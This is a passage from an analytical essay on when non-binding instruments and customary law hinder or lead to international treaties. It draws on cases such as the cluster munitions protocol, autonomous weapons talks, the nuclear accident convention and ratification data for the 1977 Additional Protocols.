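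Supporters of a convention often agree that most of the articles are already custom. In the 2019 debate, reported in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 13th meeting* (2020), Mexico said that custom causes uncertainty because it is hard to identify. Sudan wanted a conference open to every state, and a procedure for settling disputes so that states could not abuse countermeasures. Sierra Leone had earlier been cautious about a conference, but now thought the articles had become influential enough for states to adopt a convention. Slovakia had supported a convention in principle in 2001, but argued in 2019 that negotiations would endanger the acceptance that the articles had since gained.

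Sierra Leone and Slovakia thus drew opposite conclusions from the same success. Their disagreement resembles the one between Henckaerts and Bethlehem, except that there is no treaty to ratify yet. The earlier model leaves out the possibility that a government loses something if negotiations go badly. Suppose a government thinks a widely ratified convention would be worth 3 units more than the present articles, and a poorly ratified one 4 units less. If *p* is the probability of wide ratification, the government should support negotiations only if 3*p* is greater than 4(1 − *p*), or *p* exceeds about 57 per cent. But if other states adopted the convention anyway, its fear of poor ratification would become a good reason to ratify, since each new party would make that outcome less likely.

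The damage that poor ratification would do is uncertain. A state accused of a breach could argue that the governments that had declined to join the convention rejected its rules. But the United States and some other states are not parties to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which also began as a draft by the Commission, and courts and governments still treat much of it as custom. The danger is probably greatest for the disputed articles, such as those on countermeasures, because few ratifications would seem to confirm the doubts about them.

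Some opponents have additional motives. Sarvarian (2021), in *The Ossified Debate on a UN Convention on State Responsibility*, found that all five permanent members of the Security Council appeared to maintain objections to particular articles. Such a government benefits from leaving the articles as they are, because it can cite those it likes and deny that the rest are custom. But objections to the text do not reliably predict a state's position. Russia wants a conference partly because it hopes to change the text, whereas the Nordic countries, which are content with the articles, oppose one.

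Between 2013 and 2019, 92 states expressed unqualified support for a conference and only 14 expressed unqualified opposition, by Sarvarian's count. Many of the 92 did so through joint statements by African, Latin American and Caribbean states. The Sixth Committee could vote, but by custom it decides by consensus, so the minority has been able to block a conference. Sarvarian thinks the deadlock has also delayed decisions on related texts, including the Commission's articles on diplomatic protection and on the responsibility of international organisations. *ILC's New Way of Codifying International Law* describes a wider movement towards guidelines and articles that never reach a treaty conference.

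The latest decision again postponed the question of a convention. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* records that the Sixth Committee adopted a draft resolution without a vote on 21 November 2025. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/159 on 15 December, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*. The resolution commends the articles to governments again and encourages informal talks. It puts the question of a convention on the agenda for 2028, when a working group is to hold four meetings on consecutive days "with a view to taking a decision", a phrase also used in the previous resolution.

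## When non-binding or weaker agreements block a treaty and when they lead to one

The articles on state responsibility have remained non-binding for 25 years, partly because governments that value them think a treaty could do harm. Other non-binding texts have become treaties, in one case within two years. Some governments have promoted a rival instrument, a weaker agreement that states can join instead of a stronger treaty. In the earlier model, such texts can encourage or discourage ratification, but the model cannot predict which effect will be stronger.

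### Alternatives, complements and antagonists

In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) tried to specify when each outcome is likely. They call law "hard" to the extent that its rules are precise and obligatory and that a third party, such as a court, can decide disputes about them. By this definition, a binding treaty with vague duties and no court can be fairly soft.

Hard and soft law are alternatives when governments choose one or the other for its own advantages, as in Guzman and Meyer's analysis. For example, governments may choose soft law because it lets them exchange information without worrying about lawsuits.

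Non-binding agreements and treaties are complements when governments use one to build on the other. Shaffer and Pollack expect this where the most powerful states in a field broadly agree and have little to fight over. Their examples include the ozone layer and the bribery of foreign officials. In both cases, the United States took the lead, the first texts were soft, and treaties followed once members of the European Union were convinced. The United States had banned American companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, so it had good reason to want their foreign competitors bound too.

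Hard and soft law work against each other when powerful states disagree about rules that would benefit some of them at the expense of others, and more than one organisation can make rules on the subject. A government that dislikes the existing rules can then take the subject to a friendlier organisation. The European Union did this with films and television. The World Trade Organization's 1995 agreement on services set up future negotiations that could open European markets to American films. European governments responded with a Council of Europe declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, a declaration by UNESCO (the UN's cultural organisation) in 2001, and a UNESCO convention in 2005, which only the United States and Israel opposed. Shaffer and Pollack call the convention "a soft-law agreement masquerading as a convention" because it affirms a state's right to protect its culture but contains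 few real duties.

The two declarations led to one treaty, and all three texts put pressure on another. The same document can therefore help one treaty and hinder another, so it makes little sense to ask whether soft law is good or bad for treaties in general.

Shaffer and Pollack argue that a dissatisfied government will seek a binding instrument if it is sure of its interests and can find enough support, and will otherwise settle for soft law. In *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2010), a short online summary, they distinguish rules that merely conflict from rules that governments promote to undermine existing law. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) later found that governments had used both soft and hard law to undermine existing law in disputes over nuclear weapons and humanitarian intervention.

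### The cluster munitions protocol

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller bombs over a wide area. Some of these do not explode on landing and can kill civilians decades later. Governments had discussed the problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons, but only by consensus. After those talks stalled, Norway began separate negotiations, known as the Oslo process. According to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, the United States reacted to this process in 2007 by reversing its position and asking for negotiations in the CCW.

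In 2008, the Oslo process produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. By November 2011, 111 states had signed or ratified it, including Britain, France and Germany, but the largest users and producers had not. Many of these were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which negotiators had spent four years on a weaker protocol.

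Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* describes the draft that governments considered in Geneva. States would have had to give up cluster munitions made before 1980 and accept restrictions on newer ones. For 12 years after ratifying, they could have kept using newer weapons that failed the safety requirements. The United States strongly supported the draft, and China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave it at least tacit support.

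The protocol was a rival treaty, not soft law, because it would have bound every state that ratified it. Its requirements were also substantial. The United States said that the 1980 cutoff alone would cover more than two million of its weapons, and a Russian diplomat put the producers' costs in the billions of dollars. Ukraine expected to lose more than 60 per cent of its 700,000 tons, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011). France, which had joined the Oslo ban, estimated that the protocol would affect four to five times as many weapons as the ban alone.

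Opponents thought these figures exaggerated the benefit. One diplomat from a state that had joined the ban doubted that anyone still intended to use such old weapons. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian official, complained that under the draft the ban's parties were being asked for a "seal of approval for continued use" of newer ones. Several participants noted that American policy already met or exceeded the draft's requirements. The Defense Department had decided in 2008 that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. But it dropped that deadline in 2017, which would have been harder if a treaty had set it.

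The opponents also feared that the protocol would weaken the existing ban. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) reports their concern that governments would, for the first time, adopt an instrument with weaker provisions than an existing one on the same subject. Steve Goose, who led the campaign against the protocol, said it would have given "political and legal cover" to states that wanted to keep using the weapons.

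Austria, Mexico and Norway, which supported a ban, had offered their own draft in July 2011. It contained fewer binding duties than the official text and did not define cluster munitions, so it would not have listed weapons that states could keep. A precise, binding rival agreement may be more dangerous to a treaty than a declaration, because a government can cite it as permission for what the treaty prohibits.

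Not every party to the ban opposed a protocol. Australia and Germany were willing to work with the official draft, and the Irish government was prepared to negotiate one compatible with the ban, according to a statement in the records of Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2012).

On the last afternoon of the conference, 25 November, the American delegate proposed removing most of the references to the use of cluster munitions. The protocol would then regulate other matters, such as stockpiles, and could not appear to authorise use. After delegates considered the changes, Costa Rica announced, on behalf of itself and 49 other states, that the text still did not meet their concerns. When the president asked whether any party opposed the protocol, the delegate of Honduras replied that Costa Rica had just spoken for 50 countries that did. The president removed the protocol from the conference's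 final document.

Requiring consensus usually helps governments that want weak rules or none. Here it let supporters of the stronger treaty block a weaker protocol, even though the protocol would have bound only the states that chose to ratify it.

The two sides argued mainly about whether the protocol would legitimise the weapons. France's delegate, Eric Danon, said that regulating something does not legitimise it, any more than a ceiling on gas emissions legitimises pollution below the ceiling. The comparison is weaker when a complete ban already exists, because a government under pressure to join the ban can say that it has joined the protocol instead. Israel argued that the protocol could not be a step backwards for states outside the ban, which were subject only to the general law of armed conflict. That was correct, but the opponents were also considering the protocol's effect on undecided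 states and on the chance that the ban would become customary law.

The protocol could have reduced that chance. India said the states concerned produced and stockpiled more than 85 per cent of the world's cluster munitions. If they had all accepted a treaty that allowed newer models, it would have been hard to claim that custom prohibited those models. Israel already denied that the ban could be the basis of a customary rule, and Danon thought the question would take many years to answer.

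It is less clear that the protocol would have reduced ratifications of the ban. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Romania, Ukraine and Argentina all regretted its failure, and none of them had joined the ban. A weaker treaty would have been the most natural alternative for these governments. They have had no such alternative since 2011 and still have not joined the ban, and neither have the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea. If the prospect of a protocol had kept many of these states out, some of them should have joined after it disappeared. But if the protocol had been adopted, some states that later ratified the ban might have settled for the protocol instead.

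Australia thought the two treaties could have coexisted while more states gradually moved to the stronger one. In the earlier model's terms, joining the ban would have cost less for a state that had already paid to destroy its old stocks. The protocol never existed, so nobody can tell whether this lower cost would have outweighed the political cover that Goose feared.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

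Governments have also used the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They began informal talks in 2014, set up an expert group in 2016 and endorsed guiding principles in 2019. By 2025 more than 120 states supported negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), but India, Israel, Russia and the United States had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations.

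In February 2023 the United States announced a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). The declaration is soft law and covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to weapons. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces the text, which calls for a responsible human chain of command and efforts to minimise bias and accidents but does not ban any weapon.

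Campaigners saw the US declaration as an obstacle to a treaty. It came a week before Latin American and Caribbean governments were due to meet in Costa Rica to call for one, and Stop Killer Robots argued in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) that it resisted the growing momentum for a treaty. The group also called it a step back from the American position in the CCW talks, where the United States had accepted that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited.

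The US State Department (2023) told the news site Breaking Defense that the declaration was independent of the CCW talks. It said that governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, so negotiations on a treaty would probably fail. It preferred a separate proposal, made with several allies, to clarify how the existing law of armed conflict applies. It argued that supporters of a treaty should also back this proposal as an "intermediate step" towards one, because negotiators would need the same clarifications.

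A government that opposed a treaty thus described its soft-law proposal as a complement to one. The argument was reasonable, since it is hard to draft a ban on weapons without first defining them. But a government can call a proposal an intermediate step even if it doesn't intend to negotiate a treaty.

The declaration is also unlikely to have caused American opposition to a treaty. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) records that the US government had opposed a binding agreement since at least 2019 and had recommended a non-binding code of conduct in 2021. If the declaration blocked a treaty, it would have done so by persuading other governments that they no longer needed one.

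Other governments' behaviour gives little sign of this. According to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. By March 2024, 54 had done so. Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, endorsed it and agreed to chair one of the working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). In the General Assembly, 152 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 166 voted for a second one in 2024. These votes are only a rough guide to support for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that the second resolution did not order negotiations, because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them.

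The later REAIM summits show that governments can be reluctant to endorse even soft law. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, delegates considered 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments and robust testing. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed that day. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Tension between the United States and its European allies made others hesitate.

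RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the three summits. More than 50 countries endorsed the first document, in 2023, including the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the second, in 2024, including the United States but not China. Neither power endorsed the third, in A Coruña. Support from the two powers fell as the texts became more detailed, which suggests that declarations do not reliably prepare governments for binding rules.

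The A Coruña text does not seem to have satisfied the governments that wanted a treaty. The list of states in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 and includes Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that before the CCW review conference that November, these four joined Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand in proposing negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

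In September 2026, before that conference, the CCW expert group had agreed by consensus on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Participants at the conference disagreed over what to do with these elements. The ICRC wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

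Negotiators announced a compromise on the last morning. A News reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one.

Leaving the legal form open let the talks continue, but it may make the content harder to settle. A government that expects a declaration can accept strong wording at little risk, but if the text might become a treaty, the government has to check every sentence as though it would be binding. Shaffer and Pollack describe a similar effect, in which soft-law talks become less flexible once governments fear that the results will affect their legal obligations elsewhere.

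The compromise could also delay a treaty by keeping its supporters in the CCW. They could leave and hold their own conference, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did, or negotiate through the General Assembly, where consensus is not required. But Russia and the United States would probably not join the resulting treaty, so governments have a reason to wait as long as the CCW might produce something that the military powers accept. The non-binding option lets opponents offer years of further work instead of a plain refusal. Opponents could have blocked a mandate in the CCW without it, however, so it probably affected the timing more than the outcome.

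### Three non-binding texts that became treaties

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known example of soft law that led to treaties. The General Assembly adopted it in December 1948, with 48 states in favour, none against and eight abstaining. In December 1966, the Assembly adopted two binding covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Both entered into force in 1976.

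The UN intended to write a human rights treaty from the beginning. In 1947 its Commission on Human Rights planned a declaration, a covenant and measures to enforce them. The declaration was finished first because it was the easiest. It did not create the demand for a treaty, but it gave the drafters an agreed list of rights to work from. It also gave governments an achievement to celebrate while they argued about the covenant and enforcement.

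The argument was partly about which rights belonged in a treaty. Western governments mostly wanted civil and political rights, while the Soviet bloc stressed economic and social ones, and in 1952 the Assembly decided to write two covenants. The next year the United States announced it would not join either. The Eisenhower administration was trying to defeat a constitutional amendment that would have limited the effect of treaties in American law, and giving up the covenants helped reassure the amendment's supporters.

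As decolonisation proceeded, the UN grew from 58 member states in 1948 to 122 in 1966, and many of the new members wanted binding rules against racial discrimination and colonial rule. The two covenants differ from the declaration in content as well as legal form. Both open with a right of peoples to self-determination, which the declaration does not contain. They omit the declaration's right to own property, on which governments could not agree. The covenant on civil and political rights also set up a committee to examine states' reports.

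Governments moved much faster on nuclear accidents. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published voluntary guidelines on which accidents a state should report to its neighbours and what information it should give. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

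Experts met in Vienna that July and took four weeks to draft a convention on early notification, based on the guidelines. The IAEA's members adopted it on 26 September, 20 months after the guidelines and five months after the explosion. It entered into force in October. If an accident may affect other states, a party must now notify them and tell them when and where it happened and what is known about the release.

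The guidelines had not made the Soviet Union report the accident, but they saved time once the accident had created the political will for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, publicly called for an early-warning system in May, even though his country had the most to be embarrassed about. The convention still left one sensitive matter voluntary. It allows states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons but does not require them to, although the five declared nuclear powers said that they would.

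Regulating trade in dangerous chemicals took longer and involved no single crisis. Rich countries had banned some pesticides at home but were still exporting them to countries with little capacity to test or control them. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme followed with guidelines on trade in chemicals in 1987. In 1989 both agencies added a procedure called prior informed consent. Under it, an importing government learns which chemicals other countries have banned or severely restricted and decides whether to accept them. Exporting countries are supposed to respect its decision.

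By the mid-1990s most governments were taking part in the procedure. They had appointed officials to receive the notices and send replies, and exporters had found it tolerable. At the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, governments had called for a binding version by 2000. They began negotiating one in 1996 and adopted it as the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998, 13 years after the pesticide code and nine years after the consent procedure began. The main change was to give exporting countries a legal duty to prevent shipments that an importer had refused. Governments ran the new procedure voluntarily until the convention entered into force in 2004.

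This most closely matches the model's soft-law case, in which a government sets up an office that the later treaty would also require. By 1998, joining required little more from a country that already had the officials and the routine. Importing countries had also seen what the voluntary procedure lacked, because they could refuse a chemical but could not hold the exporting state legally responsible if it arrived anyway.

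### The UN norms on cyber operations

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. The norms include not damaging infrastructure that provides essential services to another country's public and not attacking the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms.

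More than a decade later, the norms are still voluntary. A larger group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, mainly because its members disputed how the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applied. Two parallel UN groups, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States, reaffirmed the norms in 2021. In July 2025 governments agreed to create a permanent forum, which can discuss new binding obligations but does not have to negotiate any. The cybercrime treaty that the UN adopted in 2024 covers criminals and police cooperation, not what states may do to one another.

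Russia has argued for a treaty, while the United States and its allies have generally made a substitution argument, that existing law and the voluntary norms are enough if states follow them. But Western governments also distrusted Russia's proposals, partly because they might give governments control over online information, and doubted that anyone could verify compliance. They would probably have opposed Russia's treaty even if the norms had never existed. The norms gave them an alternative to support, much as the 1986 declaration would have given American officials an alternative to Protocol I.

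Cyberspace has had its own shocks, including two attacks that did not lead to a treaty. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine and did billions of dollars of damage to companies worldwide. The United States blamed Russian military intelligence for both attacks.

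### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who promoted the weaker or non-binding text | Did powerful states agree? | Shock after the first text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions | The United States and other major users | The main users mostly did, but the ban's supporters did not | None | States rejected the protocol, and the main users remain outside the ban |
| Autonomous weapons | The United States, and the hosts of the military AI summits | No | None that changed the talks | Expert group has two more years |
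| Human rights | UN members, as the first part of a plan | No | None, but decolonisation changed the UN | Two covenants after 18 years |
| Nuclear accidents | The IAEA | Yes | Chernobyl | Convention after 20 months |
| Dangerous chemicals | Two UN agencies | Largely | None | Convention after 13 years |
| Cyber operations | Experts from 20 governments | On the norms, but not on a treaty | Several attacks | Norms still voluntary |

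The aims of those promoting a weaker agreement seem to matter. The human rights declaration's drafters wanted a treaty, and the agencies that ran the chemicals procedure were open to one. The United States was trying to avoid a ban when it supported the cluster munitions protocol, and it opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons when it issued its declaration. But these aims are a poor basis for prediction, because they can change and governments may not state them honestly.

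Shaffer and Pollack's condition, agreement among powerful states, fits nuclear accidents and chemicals well but human rights badly. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the human rights covenants for years, and the covenants were adopted because the General Assembly could act by majority vote. The same disagreement would have blocked a treaty in the CCW, which requires consensus. An organisation's decision rule may therefore matter as much as the views of its strongest members, at least for whether a treaty exists.

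The claim that treaties follow agreement also risks being circular, because "agreement" could include agreement that the rules should be binding. Shaffer and Pollack mean agreement on policy, which is a more useful test but harder to apply. The United States, Russia and China agreed on 11 rules of conduct in cyberspace and still disagreed about what a treaty should do.

A shock helped in only one of the six cases, Chernobyl. The cyberattacks probably didn't have the same effect because governments gain from cyber operations and the attacker can deny responsibility. The radiation from Chernobyl was easy to detect, and no government gained by hiding a reactor accident in its neighbour's territory. A disaster may speed up a treaty on accidents but do little for a treaty on weapons that states want to keep using.

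These six cases cannot show how often soft law leads to treaties or prevents them. They are well known because something notable happened, and most declarations attract no such attention. Shaffer and Pollack similarly argue that other scholars have drawn too many examples from fields in which the United States and the European Union agreed. The same criticism could apply to their own examples of conflict, such as genetically modified food, which they chose to illustrate that hard and soft law can work against each other.

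A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a selection can be. Suppose governments issue 200 non-binding declarations and later adopt 20 treaties, 15 of which follow a declaration on the same subject. Someone who looks only at the treaties will find that 75 per cent followed a declaration, even though only 7.5 per cent of the declarations were followed by a treaty. We can't tell from either figure how many treaties governments would have adopted without the declarations. To estimate that, we would need to look at similar subjects on which governments had issued no declaration. Such subjects are hard to find because governments tend to issue declarations on the problems that worry them most.

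Most of the cases also concern whether governments negotiate a treaty, not whether a particular state ratifies it. The United States voted for the Universal Declaration in 1948 but did not ratify the covenant on civil and political rights until 1992, and it has never ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. It took part in the voluntary procedure that preceded the Rotterdam Convention and signed the convention in 1998, but has not ratified it. By contrast, it joined the convention on nuclear accidents within two years of its adoption.

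## What ratification records and statistical studies show

The dates on which states joined the Additional Protocols do not clearly show a rise or fall in joining after the ICRC published its study in March 2005. Fewer states should have joined after the study if Bethlehem was right that custom weakens the case for a treaty, and more if Henckaerts was right that custom makes states less hesitant.

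### Ratifications before and after the study

Switzerland keeps the official records of both treaties. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Protocole additionnel aux Conventions de Genève du 12 août 1949* gives the date on which each party joined Protocol I, and the department's list of the same title gives those dates for Protocol II. The lists leave out states that have since dissolved, such as Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, so anyone counting the parties in an earlier year has to add them back.

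Protocol I had 27 parties at the end of 1982, about 98 at the end of 1990 and 162 in March 2005. It now has 175. The figures for Protocol II are 23, about 88, 158 and 170. (Henckaerts gave 157 for 2005, probably because Qatar had joined only that January.)

| Period (April to March) | New parties to Protocol I | New parties to Protocol II |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | 44 | 44 |
| 1995–2000 | 19 | 22 |
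| 2000–2005 | 7 | 10 |
| 2005–2010 | 7 | 7 |
| 2010–2015 | 5 | 3 |
| 2015–2020 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020–2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Since April 2025 | 1 | 1 |

In the ten years before the study, 26 states joined Protocol I, or 2.6 a year. In the ten years after it, 12 did, or 1.2 a year. The rate for Protocol II fell from 3.2 a year to 1.0. This looks like support for Bethlehem, but most of the fall came before the study. Seven states joined Protocol I in the five years before publication and seven in the five years after. (Iraq joined the day after the second period ended.)

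There were also fewer states left to join. In April 1995, 55 states were outside Protocol I, and 25 of them, or 45 per cent, joined in the next ten years. In April 2005, 31 were outside, and nine, or 29 per cent, joined in the next ten years. These figures leave out Serbia, which took over Yugoslavia's earlier ratification, and three parties that were not in a position to join in 2005: Montenegro, South Sudan and Palestine. Measured this way, the rate fell by about a third instead of a half, and five more ratifications in the second decade would have kept it level.

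Even a fall in the share of non-parties that join each year is weak evidence, because the most willing states join first. Suppose 80 states are outside a treaty. Sixty are fairly willing, each with a 20 per cent chance of joining in any year, and the other 20 are reluctant, each with a 1 per cent chance. The average chance in the first year is about 15 per cent. After ten years, about six willing states and 18 reluctant ones remain outside, and the average chance is about 6 per cent, although no state has become less willing to join.

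Since April 2015, ratification of Protocol I has almost stopped. This could be a delayed effect of the study, since courts and governments came to rely on it gradually. But by then only 22 states had not joined, and most of them had been able to for decades.

### The twelve non-parties of 2007

In his 2007 reply to the American lawyers, Henckaerts named twelve states that had joined the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property in wartime but not Protocol I, to show that a state can join one treaty on the law of war and stay out of another. The twelve were Azerbaijan, India, Indonesia, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Malaysia, Morocco, Myanmar, Pakistan, Thailand and Turkey. In total, 27 states were outside Protocol I at the time.

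Only two of the twelve have joined Protocol I since, Iraq in April 2010 and Morocco in June 2011. Of the other 15 states that were not parties in 2007, Fiji, Afghanistan, the Philippines and Andorra have joined. The remaining ten on Henckaerts's list had already accepted one treaty on how armies may fight, so they probably object to something in Protocol I rather than to such treaties in general.

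Iraq's choice fits neither prediction well. In 2010 it joined Protocol I, on international wars, but not Protocol II, on civil wars. It was then fighting insurgents at home and was not at war with another state, so the treaty it declined was the one more likely to constrain it. Custom already covered most of Protocol II, and Henckaerts's argument should have applied to that treaty at least as strongly as to Protocol I.

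Changes of government or statehood explain many of the other ratifications since 2005. Timor-Leste, Montenegro and South Sudan were new states, and Iraq and Afghanistan had new governments after American-led invasions. Montenegro, Nauru, South Sudan and Palestine each became party to the 1949 Geneva Conventions and Protocol I in the same year. The burden of the ratification process, K in the earlier model, was probably small for these four because their officials were already handling many similar treaties.

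### What states were told, and what they said

The Swiss lists record whether a state attached a reservation or declaration when it joined, but not why it joined. There is little evidence about motives from other sources.

Supporters of the Protocols put Henckaerts's argument to the non-parties. *40th Anniversary of the Additional Protocols of 1977 of the Geneva Conventions*, a 2017 appeal, asked them to consider whether their original objections still mattered, given that the Protocols now mostly express customary law. It noted that some governments had feared that Protocol I would limit nuclear weapons and that they would lose control over law and order under Protocol II. Since the appeal, one state has joined Protocol I and two have joined Protocol II. The argument may have reassured some governments, but it has persuaded very few to ratify.

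In September 2024, the ICRC and six governments began the Global IHL Initiative, a campaign for humanitarian law. Nine months later, Andorra joined both 1977 Protocols and the 2005 protocol on the red crystal emblem, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2025). No other state has joined either of the 1977 Protocols since the campaign began.

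In *Information received from Andorra*, a reply to the UN about the Protocols, Andorra mentioned that it takes part in the initiative. It did not say that the initiative had led it to ratify, nor did it mention custom. It called humanitarian law a cornerstone of its foreign policy and noted that, fortunately, it had never needed to apply the treaties it had ratified.

Andorra has no army, yet it joined the Geneva Conventions in 1993. Under the earlier model, a state with so little to gain or lose would not bother to ratify. Andorra's decision suggests that some governments value membership as a statement of what they stand for, and custom cannot replace that benefit.

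### Eight states that had joined only Protocol I

Protocol II allows a more useful comparison because the Yugoslavia tribunal declared the treaty's core to be customary law on a known date, in the *Tadić* decision of October 1995. Ten years earlier, eight states belonged to Protocol I but not to Protocol II: Angola, Cuba, Cyprus, Mexico, Mozambique, Syria, Vietnam and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo).

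None of the eight joined Protocol II in the ten years before the decision, but four joined in the ten years after it: Cyprus in 1996, Cuba in 1999, and Mozambique and the Congo in 2002. We would expect this if Henckaerts's argument were right, and it is the strongest evidence for that argument in the two lists.

But the Cold War and Mozambique's civil war had also ended. The Congo joined in December 2002, as its government and the main rebel groups were agreeing to share power. A treaty on civil wars is less threatening to a government that expects peace. Greece and Colombia, which had joined Protocol I after the eight, also joined Protocol II shortly before *Tadić*, so the move toward Protocol II may already have begun.

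The 2005 study listed many more customary rules for civil wars than the tribunal had. If recognition as custom had encouraged the ratifications after 1995, the study might have encouraged more. When the study was published, five parties to Protocol I had not joined Protocol II: Angola, Mexico, North Korea, Syria and Vietnam. Only Angola has joined since, in 2019. But these may have been the most reluctant states, and five are too few to settle whether recognition encouraged ratification.

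Most states seem to have treated joining the two Protocols as a single decision, even though custom overlaps with the two treaties to different degrees. Of the 26 states that joined Protocol I in the ten years before the study, 25 joined Protocol II on the same day. The exception, France, had joined Protocol II in 1984.

### When states ratify the laws of war

Political scientists have studied ratification with event history analysis. They follow each state from the year it could first join a treaty, estimate its chance of joining in each year, and drop it from the data once it joins. This partly fixes the problem with the raw counts, because it compares each year's ratifications only with the number of states that have not yet joined.

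In *Regulating Conflict*, Wallace applied the method to the 1949 Geneva Conventions and the two Protocols. His data on the Protocols cover 145 states from 1977 to 2000. He asked whether states that have suffered wars are more eager for rules that limit war or less willing to be bound by them.

He found that they are less willing. For Protocol I, he measured the average number of insurgencies a state had fought per year over the previous ten years. An increase of one in this average reduced the odds of ratifying in a given year by about 71 per cent. (The odds are the chance that a state ratifies divided by the chance that it does not.) If a state with no recent insurgencies had a 4 per cent chance of ratifying each year, a state that had fought one throughout the decade would have a chance of about 1.2 per cent. Over ten years, their chances of ratifying would be about one in three and one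 in nine, respectively.

The estimated effect of civil wars on ratifying Protocol II was smaller and could have been due to chance. The effect was clearer when Wallace removed a measure of government repression, which tends to be high in states with civil wars. He also mistakenly cites the Philippines, which has fought several long insurgencies, as having refused both Protocols. It had joined Protocol II in 1986.

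Wallace did not test the effect of custom, and his data end before the ICRC study, but his results matter for any such test. States that fight insurgencies are slow to join Protocol I, and they also produce much of the practice from which lawyers infer custom. A researcher who did not control for war could find that well-documented custom correlates with low ratification, when war had caused both.

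Two of his other findings bear on the earlier model. A state was more likely to join Protocol I when more of its region had joined. An increase of ten percentage points in the region's share raised the odds by about 23 per cent. Neighbours may be copying one another or facing similar pressures, but the result is consistent with the idea that B, the benefit of joining, depends on who else is a party. A common-law legal system, in which judges have more freedom to interpret the law, lowered the odds by about 55 per cent. Wallace suggests that governments in these countries fear how their courts might interpret a treaty. Such courts may also be able to develop the law from custom, so staying out of the treaty may protect these governments less than they hope.

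### Hard treaties and vague treaties

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, used a much larger sample of 220 environmental treaties and 160 countries between 1950 and 2000. For each treaty and each year, they recorded whether each eligible country had joined, which gave them about 538,000 observations.

The study classed a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement provisions, and a procedure for settling disputes. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 has all three. The 1992 UN climate convention has only a dispute settlement procedure, so the study classed it as "soft", although it is a binding treaty. The data did not include soft law in the usual sense, such as declarations.

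In a given year, a country's odds of ratifying a hard treaty were about 24 per cent lower than its odds of ratifying a soft one. Because ratification in any one year is rare, the yearly difference in probability is small. A country with a 1 per cent chance each year of joining a soft treaty has about an 18 per cent chance of joining within 20 years, compared with about 14 per cent for a hard treaty.

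This result suggests a limit to Henckaerts's argument. Custom seldom contains the features that deter countries from ratifying, so it would already impose only a small share (*t*) of a hard treaty's burden.

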